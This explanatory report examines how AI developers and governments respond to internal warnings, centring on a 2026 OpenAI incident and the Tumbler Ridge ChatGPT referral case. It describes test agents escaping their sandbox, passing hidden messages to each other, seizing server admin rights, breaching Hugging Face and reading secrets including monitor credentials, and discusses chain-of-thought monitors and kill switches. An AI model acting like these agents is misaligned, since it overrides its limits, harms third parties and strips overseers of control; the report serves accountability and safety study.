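# How AI developers and governments respond to internal warnings of serious harm, and why action is often delayed

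## What counts as an internal warning, and how delay is measured

An internal warning comes from an organisation's own staff or monitoring software and concerns serious harm that the organisation's products or decisions could cause. Companies that build artificial intelligence receive these warnings, as do public agencies that use software to decide who gets a benefit. Some warnings lead to action the same day, but others lead to none for months or years while the harm continues.

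Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, gave such a warning in the winter of 2023–24. He had found that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's tool for making pictures from written prompts, added violent or sexualised content that nobody had asked for. O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* that Microsoft first told Jones to take his findings to OpenAI, whose image model the tool used, and he did. In December he also posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, and by his account Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete it. He then took his concerns to Senate staff and Washington state's attorney general. On 6 March 2024, after three months, he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator. By 8 March Microsoft had blocked several of the offending prompts, though the tool still produced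 violent car-crash scenes, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024).

The response took about three months if counted from Jones's first attempts, and two days if counted from his letter to the board. Both figures are correct, so "internal warning" and "delay" need careful definitions.

### Terms

An *internal report* is a warning of harm or danger that a person or monitoring system inside an organisation raises to people there. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the main European Union law on whistleblowing, defines internal reporting more narrowly, as communication about "breaches", meaning conduct that is unlawful or defeats the purpose of the law in listed fields such as product safety and data protection. An engineer who warns managers that a lawful product will hurt people has made an internal report, but the directive may not protect it.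 An automated alarm falls outside the directive because only a natural person can be a reporting person.

A *whistleblower* is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. In everyday speech the word usually means someone who goes to regulators or newspapers, but under this wider definition Jones was a whistleblower before he wrote to anyone outside Microsoft. Definitions of "insider" also vary. The directive covers former workers, job applicants and contractors' staff, whereas *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) leaves open whether to cover contractors, because covering them strengthens accountability but may require extra reporting channels. *Retaliation* is punishing a person for making a report, for example by dismissal, demotion or harassment.

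A *credible report* has enough support to justify investigation or precaution, whether or not it later proves true. A *false alarm* is a report that people act on although the danger is not real. A report can be both. For example, clearing a building because of smoke is sensible even if the smoke came from a toaster. How much support is enough depends on how much harm would result from a false alarm and from a missed danger. The directive applies a related test, protecting reporters only if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it. This test does not determine what the recipient should do.

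The *response interval* is the time from a warning to the first action that reduces the danger it describes.

### The forms a warning takes

| Form | Who receives it | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Automated alert | On-call engineers or security staff | Investigate, stop the process or let it run |
| Reviewer's recommendation | An investigations or policy team | Close the case, restrict the user or make a *referral*, a decision to pass information about a user to the police |
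| Objection before launch | Managers of the product | Delay the launch, change the product or go ahead |
| Email or memo to executives | Senior managers | Order almost anything, including nothing |
| Legal advice | Executives; in government, senior officials and ministers | Stop the practice, ask for a second opinion or accept the legal risk |
| Hotline report | A compliance team | Assign an investigator or pass the report upwards |
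| Disclosure to a regulator | A public authority | Investigate and use whatever enforcement powers it has |
| Open letter | The public, the press, legislators | Apply pressure; nobody has a duty to answer |
| Public resignation | The same audience | Apply pressure, without an insider still in place to follow up |

The people who see a warning first often have the least authority, or authority over only a narrow area. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, probing the company's research network during a test. The alert went to on-call staff, who investigated and advised that the test did not need to stop. They could advise on that one test, but people above them had to decide whether such tests were safe at all.

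Reviewers of user accounts are in a similar position. According to *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), a comparison of six AI companies' published policies, OpenAI's process starts with detection, followed by human review, an in-depth investigation, and finally referral. Even if a reviewer early in this process is rightly alarmed, the police won't be told unless someone at a later stage agrees.

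Hotlines have less power than they appear to. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff report anonymously to an "Integrity Line" run by the Compliance team. For reports of misconduct, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. For concerns about the safety of an AI model, Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. They may find that this is the case, or they may refer the concern to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. The policy says that this review is not a formal investigation, and it does not list stopping a launch among the steps Compliance can take. One defence of this limit is that informed people often disagree about safety questions, and a hotline team is poorly placed to overrule researchers. But it also means that a hotline report about a dangerous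 model does not reduce the danger until it reaches someone outside the hotline team who can act on it.

Legal advice, by contrast, usually goes straight to people with the power to act and then stays out of public view. The directive does not affect legal privilege, the confidentiality between lawyer and client, so a lawyer's warning can stay secret even where the law would protect an engineer who disclosed the same danger.

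*Escalation* means passing a warning to someone with more authority or to an outside body. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 well-known cases from several industries between 1978 and 2020. Half of the whistleblowers first reported internally, and at least 83 per cent made their last report externally. Employers retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases, a range that reflects gaps in the record. Among people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission for their information, three-quarters had first tried to report internally, according to *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to AI firms to publish their whistleblowing policies. A disclosure to a regulator is therefore often a second or third warning, and measuring the response time from that disclosure leaves out the earlier warnings.

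Regulators have begun to build reporting channels specifically for AI. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models anonymously write to the EU's AI Office and answer its follow-up questions. Companies may also have to report their own *serious incidents*. These are events involving an AI system that are grave enough for a law to require a report to an authority, though the exact test differs between laws. Some of these reporting duties fall on *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

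An open letter has no such addressee. In 2024, current and former employees of frontier developers, together with other AI researchers, signed one titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It could have an effect only if readers chose to act on it.

### The stages of a response

The response to a danger has seven stages. Somebody notices the danger and reports it. The report reaches a person with authority, who judges it credible. The organisation decides what to do, the action takes effect, and outsiders learn what happened. The order can vary. For example, Associated Press readers knew about the Copilot Designer problem before Microsoft blocked the prompts. Stages can also coincide, as when an automated system detects a danger and immediately sends an alert.

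The measured delay can vary greatly depending on which dates are used, as an invented case shows. On 3 March a tester at a chatbot company notices that the chatbot gives wrong medicine doses to people who write in Spanish. She spends a week confirming the fault, then tells her manager on 10 March. The manager thanks her on 12 March and forwards the message to the head of safety on 24 March. The safety team reproduces the fault on 2 April. On 9 April the executives decide to switch off medical answers in Spanish, and engineers finish the job on 11 April. A retrained model replaces the old one on 5 May. The company tells its users on 20 May.

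| The clock starts | The clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Tester tells her manager | Manager thanks her | 2 |
| Executives decide | Engineers switch the answers off | 2 |
| Message reaches the head of safety | Engineers switch the answers off | 18 |
| **Tester tells her manager** | **Engineers switch the answers off** | **32** |
| Tester notices the fault | Engineers switch the answers off | 39 |
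| Tester tells her manager | Retrained model goes out | 56 |
| Tester notices the fault | Company tells its users | 78 |

The response interval is 32 days, although the company's press office could truthfully report a delay of two days and a critic could truthfully report 78. The message took 14 days to reach someone with authority, and the company then took nine days to confirm the fault, seven to decide what to do and two to carry out the decision. This breakdown is more useful than the total. Nine days spent reproducing a fault may be sound practice, but 14 days in a manager's inbox are hard to defend unless the manager was using that time to deal with the message. The interval excludes the tester's own week of checking, although that first stage can be the longest where staff hesitate to speak up.

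Medicine has measurements of this kind. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked up three dates for each drug: its launch, the first published report of the harm and the first withdrawal in any country. The median time was 8 years from launch to first report, 6 from first report to withdrawal and 18 from launch to withdrawal (medians need not add up). For drugs launched after 1960, these figures fell to 4, 3 and 10 years. Reports of harm came sooner for newer drugs, but quicker reports were not associated with quicker withdrawal afterwards, which a single figure from launch to withdrawal would have hidden.

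### Four kinds of response

Withdrawing a drug is a regulator's last and most severe option. Before that, it can require a new warning on the label, specify which patients must not take the drug, or suspend the licence. The six-year median therefore probably overstates the response interval in the strict sense, because some patients will have been partly protected before the drug was withdrawn.

Responses to a warning fall into four kinds. An *investigation* finds out whether the danger is real. A *temporary precaution*, such as a suspension, reduces the danger while people investigate. A *lasting correction* removes the cause. *Disclosure* tells outsiders about the danger, which can reduce it if they are able to protect themselves. The temporary precaution matters most when the evidence is thin. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined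 95 drugs that authorities or makers withdrew after deaths. For 47 per cent of those launched after 1950, more than two years passed between the first reported death and the withdrawal. The paper urged regulators to consider early suspension, which requires less proof than a permanent ban.

A developer can respond to a warning in several ways in quick succession and still leave the danger in place. After a second alert, on 5 July 2026, OpenAI took the server that its agents had compromised offline, and over that day and the next it fixed the weaknesses it had found. Tests resumed on 7 July. From 8 July, agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same software, and from there they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. The length of the delay after the second alert depends on how the danger is defined. It was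 about a day if the danger was one set of flaws, but it lasted until after the break-in if the danger was agents breaking out of their test environment.

Neither an acknowledgement nor an apology reduces danger, so an organisation could meet all of the following deadlines while the response interval kept running. Under the European Union directive, an organisation must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback on its "follow-up" within three months of the acknowledgement. That follow-up can be an enquiry or simply the closure of the procedure. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and to send an update within 30 days, but its policy gives no number of days for AI safety concerns.

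### Two limits on the evidence

Warnings that came before a disaster become public far more often than warnings that someone heeded or that were wrong. Suppose a company dismisses 90 similar alerts in a year and two of them precede a disaster. Outsiders will hear only about those two and will think the staff missed obvious warnings. The staff were wrong about one alert in 45, which may still be far too many if the disasters are large, but is a different fault from missing obvious warnings.

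The research has the same gap. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only whistleblowers whose reports succeeded, since failed reports and unreported wrongdoing often never come to light. Lists of famous cases also leave out problems that managers fixed within a week. The drug studies include only withdrawn drugs. They omit drugs whose first alarming reports proved mistaken and harmful drugs that have not been withdrawn anywhere, so they can't be used to estimate how long regulators take over a typical warning. Companies could fill part of the gap by publishing how many internal reports they receive and what became of them. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI was the only major AI company that published its whistleblowing policy in late 2025, and it had not committed to publishing such figures.

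The other limit is hindsight. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran three experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's view of what came before it. Participants who knew the outcome saw it as more or less inevitable, and overestimated what they would have known without being told. Fischhoff called the sense of inevitability "creeping determinism", according to PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005). In *Judgment and Decision Making* he traces the idea partly to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which examined how people came to blame the naval commander for missing signals buried in noise.

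The experimental evidence for this well-known idea is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Even so, there is little downside to judging the recipients of a warning by the information they had at the time, which is much the same standard the directive applies to the reporter.

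That standard does not excuse everyone. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), could pick out the signs because the breach had already happened, and OpenAI writes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". But responders did not need hindsight to know that agents were using an internal server to pass each other messages and reach further into the network, because they had already traced the alert to this activity by the time the on-call staff let the June test continue.

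## OpenAI's early alarms before the Hugging Face break-in, 2026

Three times before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI staff saw the company's agents doing things it had tried to make impossible. An internal team noticed agents on the internet in late May, the alert of 27 June came next, and on 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of a shared server. Months before the break-in, two employees had also told executives in writing that the company was not monitoring its tests properly.

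In July, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. It had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities before deciding how to restrain them. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product. The other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and it did most of the damage.

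### The sequence

The May signal came from training runs, before the ExploitGym tests. On 26 May, agents reached the internet from an environment where OpenAI had meant to block access. At about the same time, an internal team noticed instances of this and saw an agent leaving messages for others on the shared server. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August does not name the team or describe anything it did next. Other agents made unauthorised changes on Hugging Face's own site, also on 26 May. OpenAI considers these changes unrelated to the July intrusion and does not say whether the team saw them.

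Agents gained administrator rights on the server on the evening of 26 June, and the monitoring tool raised its alert on 27 June. The on-call staff did not discover that the agents had these rights, and the agents kept working on the server for another week, until the load made it fail late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, staff found signs of administrator-level control and opened a security incident. They had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July and reported the flaw to the software's maker the same day. The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet less than a day later, by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

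The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Axios reported that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and the next day staff traced both that activity and the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

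| Date | What staff saw | What OpenAI did | Days until the intrusion began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May (about the 26th) | Agents on the internet without permission and leaving messages for each other | No action that it has described | About 46 |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test | Let the test continue | 14 |
| 5 July | Agents in control of a shared server | Took the server offline that day, made repairs, resumed tests on 7 July | 6 |

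Tests had been running again for four days when the intrusion began.

The response time again depends on the end point. The server was removed on 5 July, about 40 days after the May observation and eight days after the June alert. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, about 54 days after the observation and 22 days after the alert. The figures based on 19 July are probably the better ones.

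On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, which was quick compared with the previous weeks. But in those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

Sources differ on when the two companies first spoke. Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, published in July, reported that they first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July, citing Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and three other people familiar with the investigation. A month later, OpenAI dated its first contact to 17 July, when it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the same date. Both accounts can be right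 if Wolf was thinking of the first conversation about who was responsible. By OpenAI's account, it found out that its own agents were responsible three days after first contacting Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI told it.

An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the Reuters article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked what they were. The article's general outline has held up. Reuters reported that staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, but it could not establish why they were looking. The alert of 19 July would explain why.

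### The emails to executives

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times, 29 September 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models while it tested their abilities. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures afterwards. The article also quotes staff who said that colleagues had been raising similar concerns for months, and that managers brushed them aside or acted too slowly.

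Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company was committed to safety and took any report or concern seriously. He pointed to its internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some development. He did not dispute the exchange of emails in the remarks the Times printed.

The reporters saw the emails themselves, which is much better evidence than someone's memory of them. But they gave no dates, so outsiders can't tell how long before the break-in the emails were sent, and the claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' word. If executives read the warning, answered it and gave a reason, "overruled" is more accurate than the headline's "ignored".

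The employees were right on the substance. OpenAI had already built monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces while working, and was using them on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company was not using them on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded version of the monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

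That replay probably makes the system look slightly better than it would have been at the time, because OpenAI had since studied the incident closely and improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. The 30 hours also seem to be counted from a later escape than the one on 8 July, which came more than three days before the breach. And an alert only helps if someone acts on it, which did not happen on 27 June. Even so, 30 hours is a long time to have a specific warning, and the employees had asked for roughly this kind of system.

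The executives' reason for refusing only partly fits the case. A release date might explain hurried tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not why OpenAI ran the same tests without these monitors on a research prototype that had no release date.

One of Reuters's sources said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, which, if true, would be a worse problem than missing monitors. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, and Reuters could not establish any link to the break-in. Greg Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, asked OpenAI about the claim in August. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that no OpenAI document had "described, confirmed, or denied" these cases.

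### Why nobody joined the signals up

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not know what another team had seen in May. It says neither the agents' message exchange nor its significance was "apparent" to them. They therefore treated the compromised server as a security problem with a known cause, fixed the cause and allowed testing to restart.

This explanation is incomplete, because the May team was not the only group that knew. The on-call staff who investigated the alert on 27 June traced it to the same message exchange, only eight days before the July incident. OpenAI has not said which part of the company the May team belonged to, and a research team may well have no routine contact with the people who handle security incidents. It is much harder to explain how a finding by the on-call responders failed to reach the leaders in charge of incident response.

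*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's technical report, objects that the report contains essentially no reasoning from any OpenAI employee. The objection is fair, because outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's August publications whether the June responders wrote down what they had found, whether they told anybody, or why they thought the test could safely go on. Failing to record the findings, failing to report them, and misjudging the risk would each need a different remedy.

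Part of the answer may be that the signals looked like different kinds of event. In May the agents were looking for files that they needed for their tasks but could not open. Researchers routinely see models take improper shortcuts, and OpenAI says it has patched the great majority of those it has found. In June a security tool reported hacking activity during a hacking test. The July incident began as an outage. Someone who knew about all three would have seen agents repeatedly getting round OpenAI's barriers over nearly six weeks and sharing what they learned, a pattern far more alarming than any one of the events.

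Four people familiar with OpenAI's methods told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. This would explain an unnoticed signal better than it explains this case, in which people had noticed the signals and investigated one in June.

In its technical report, OpenAI promises a protocol setting out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can pause a run or approve its restart. This suggests that the company thinks its procedures for handling warnings were at fault. If it was still working out in August who could approve a restart, then probably either no one was clearly responsible for the 7 July decision or the person responsible saw only the security side of the problem.

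### What each signal justified on its own

Nobody had all three signals together, so rather than asking whether the combination should have stopped the tests, it is fairer to ask what each signal justified for the people who received it.

The May observation justified stopping the affected training runs and telling the security team, but not halting work across the company. As far as is publicly known, the team had seen no harm to anyone, and the agents' aims were mundane. But a model keeps learning for as long as a training run continues. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, and the agents that rebuilt the message exchange on 8 July ran on a model that had trained during the intervening weeks. Acting in May might have produced a different model as well as a more secure server.

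The emails were a general warning about the company's practices. On their own, they justified finding out which tests ran without monitoring and turning monitoring on for the riskiest ones, but not stopping every test. A release deadline is a poor reason to refuse such a check.

Of all the signals, the 27 June alert most clearly should have halted a test on its own, at least long enough for staff to inspect the server. An inspection would have had a good chance of finding the administrator accounts that staff found on 5 July. The on-call staff already knew what had caused the alert, and stopping would have meant losing one run of one test. There was also a scientific reason to stop. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, and if they could pass each other messages, the scores no longer measured what each could do alone. In their defence, the on-call staff had the hardest job that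 day. A team that stops a hacking test whenever a security tool detects hacking will never finish one, and they could not have guessed that Hugging Face would be the victim.

OpenAI's first moves on 5 July were quick and sensible. Casar writes that OpenAI allowed evaluations to continue after both the June and the July alerts, which is slightly unfair to the July responders, who at least interrupted the tests. The mistake was restarting the tests after repairs that addressed how the agents had taken control of the server, but not why agents in a test were attacking their own company's infrastructure. Two days was enough to repair the server, but answering that question needed longer. A company can't do much about a human intruder's motives, but OpenAI could have left these agents switched off until it understood them, or switched on the monitors it already owned.

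Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July gave OpenAI a further, external warning. It came too late to prevent the intrusion, but it described an attack by autonomous agents while OpenAI was still running the agents responsible. Staff who did not know about the events of May or June had little reason to suspect OpenAI, so their enquiry on 17 July was natural. Anyone who did know had good reason to check, and an earlier check could have prevented the loss of OpenAI's own secrets on 19 July.

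OpenAI's blog post of 26 August says the early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, which is harder on the company than the "could" in the technical report of the same day. "Should" is right for the June alert and for the decision to restart in July. Whether it is right for the May observation depends on what the team saw and whom it told, and neither is public.

### The pauses and the faster halt

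OpenAI began responding within hours of learning what had happened and continued for months. By 20 July it had blocked all runs of ExploitGym. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model, and four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family.

A wider pause followed in August, announced on the 18th in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For two weeks the company suspended reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that. The break-in was one reason for the pause. Another was that OpenAI had decided on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, the level at which its own rules require the strictest controls. It is therefore impossible to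 say how long the pause would have lasted if the break-in had been the only reason.

The most important change from August is that staff must justify continuing an activity after a most serious alert, whereas in June they let the test go on because they saw no need to stop it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, responders must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The new approach leads to more false alarms, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

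OpenAI soon failed to follow the rule in a real incident. On 20 September, a research model in training got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) reports that the first outside reply reached the model at 9:50, the monitoring system raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw the alert at 10:05. An automatic stop should then have ended the run, but it failed, which left staff unsure whether they should stop the run themselves. Someone did so at 12:34, about two hours after the 30-minute limit had passed.

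Those two hours had few consequences, and OpenAI called the episode much less serious than the earlier ones. Detection had improved from weeks in the summer to minutes. The human decision was still slow, because people who expect a machine to act will wait to see whether it has. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

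OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's response to the failed stop, a central system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the models checks with the central system whether that job may continue. Once someone cancels the job, the model gets no further permission. If the central system breaks down, all requests fail, so a fault stops the models rather than letting them run unsupervised.

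A faster halt shortens only the last stage of a response. It would have made no difference on 27 June, when the staff decided not to stop, and almost none on 5 July, when they stopped promptly but restarted too soon. It matters more when combined with automatic monitoring, because a monitoring system can now order a stop without waiting for a person, which was the step that failed in September.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is about restarts. It divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models constantly try to break out, to test the barriers. Any research job that runs agents also needs an approved *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence,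 that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says such documents are still a goal, since nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

With these reviews in place, whoever restarted the tests on 7 July would have faced a useful question. But OpenAI still conducts the reviews of its own work. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but the November document gives no outsider the power to refuse.

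Internal warnings now appear to carry more weight. Frenkel and colleagues reported that on 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. In the emails from some months earlier, the release date had taken priority. Since 16 September, any employee has also been able to flag suspected model misbehavior. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, with no fixed limit for larger ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that this promise followed criticism that the company had acknowledged some incidents only when third parties reported them. It also followed a Reuters report that officials had known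 OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and had not disclosed it.

### What outsiders have been able to examine

OpenAI did let three independent researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They worked at OpenAI for six days in total and took no payment from it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published, apart from the scope and terms of the review. They reported that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

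The researchers' review covered 26 June to 13 July and focused on the last week, which OpenAI defined as in scope, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The review excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation and its plans for putting things right. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published or check its claims.

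The review was a valuable examination of the agents' behaviour, but it did not cover the staff's. No independent person has published an examination of what the May team reported, why the on-call staff let the test continue, or who approved the restart. The public record on these questions consists of OpenAI's own account and what employees have told journalists.

Casar made much the same complaint to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 2 September. He had sent questions about the incident on 10 August, and OpenAI's reply on 31 August mostly referred him to material it had already published. He wrote that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release. He still wanted to know how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, how the company had classified the models' risk before the tests, and whether it had told any government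 agency about the incident. He set a deadline of 15 September for full answers.

A letter from a member of Congress can't compel a company to hand over documents, but other inquiries may get further. TechSpot reports that the break-in has prompted a Senate investigation. Axios reported that in the last week of August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, and that attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents. The obvious place for investigators to start would be the messages that staff sent each other in late May and on 27 June.

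## The ChatGPT account flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers examined it. In June 2025, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated how to respond, and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal article that revealed the case. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police.

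Van Rootselaar moved to a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it failed to detect her, and the company says it found the second account only after police released her name. On 10 February 2026, about eight months after the ban, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. The attack wounded another 27 people, according to the B.C. government (2026).

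OpenAI banned the account in June, so it could fairly say that it responded within the month. The ban addressed only the risk that ChatGPT would assist someone violent, and only until the user opened another account. The reviewers who wanted to call the police feared that she would shoot people, and OpenAI did nothing to reduce that danger before the attack. By the definition of the response interval used here, OpenAI therefore did not respond in time.

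### What "imminent" and "credible" required

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral would have required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote instead that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O’Leary, 2026). Reviewers who look for planning will refer fewer people than reviewers who look for risk, because people can be dangerous before they have planned anything.

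A third wording appeared in an August 2025 blog post, two months after the ban. Under that wording, which Al-Sibai quoted in Futurism, reviewers who found an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" might refer the case to the police. It did not separately require the threat to be credible.

A threat is *credible* to the extent that there is reason to think the person means it and could carry it out, and *imminent* if the person would carry it out soon. Suppose a man writes that he will attack his former workplace next spring, names the building and mentions the rifle he has bought. His threat is credible but not imminent. If another man complains that his flatmate ate his leftovers and writes that he will murder him tonight, the threat is imminent on its face but hardly credible. A company that refers only threats that are both credible and imminent would not refer either man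 to the police.

Imminence matters because probably only the police can stop an attack that is hours away, whereas over several months a relative or doctor might help, or the person might lose interest. Predictions about the distant future are also more often wrong. But a strict imminence requirement excludes the threats that leave the most time for a careful response. It also works badly with bans, because a company that has banned a user can no longer see whether a distant threat is becoming imminent.

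OpenAI was probably right that no attack was imminent in June, since none came for eight months. Evidence from a US criminal case also supports this. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a person in Washington state for allegedly giving Van Rootselaar advice and money during the six months before the shooting, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026). The accused has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, that part of the planning began in about August, after the ban.

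Credibility is harder to judge from outside OpenAI. Mother Jones reported that the company had banned the first account over conversations about an attack on a real, famous shopping mall. Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* notes that the magazine did not describe its sources. If the report is right, the conversations named a target, but it was not the school.

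Some staff apparently thought the account met both halves of the test. The Next Web (2026), also drawing on the Journal, reports that reviewers saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and that the company's leaders applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold". The disagreement may therefore have been more about how strictly to read the rule than about the facts.

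### Who decided

Accounts differ on how many employees wanted to call the police and who decided against it. Cia Edmonds, whose daughter survived being shot at the school, has said that 12 employees wanted to call, but the Journal reported that a dozen discussed the account and only some of them urged a report. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, writes that the group itself decided against contacting the police, while The Decoder attributes the decision to management. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI say that two employees who reviewed the account judged the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

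Thirty lawsuits filed on 2 September allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the global affairs team overruled it, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Global affairs handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Sam Altman ratified it. Lawyers use that phrase for claims they believe but do not know at first hand.

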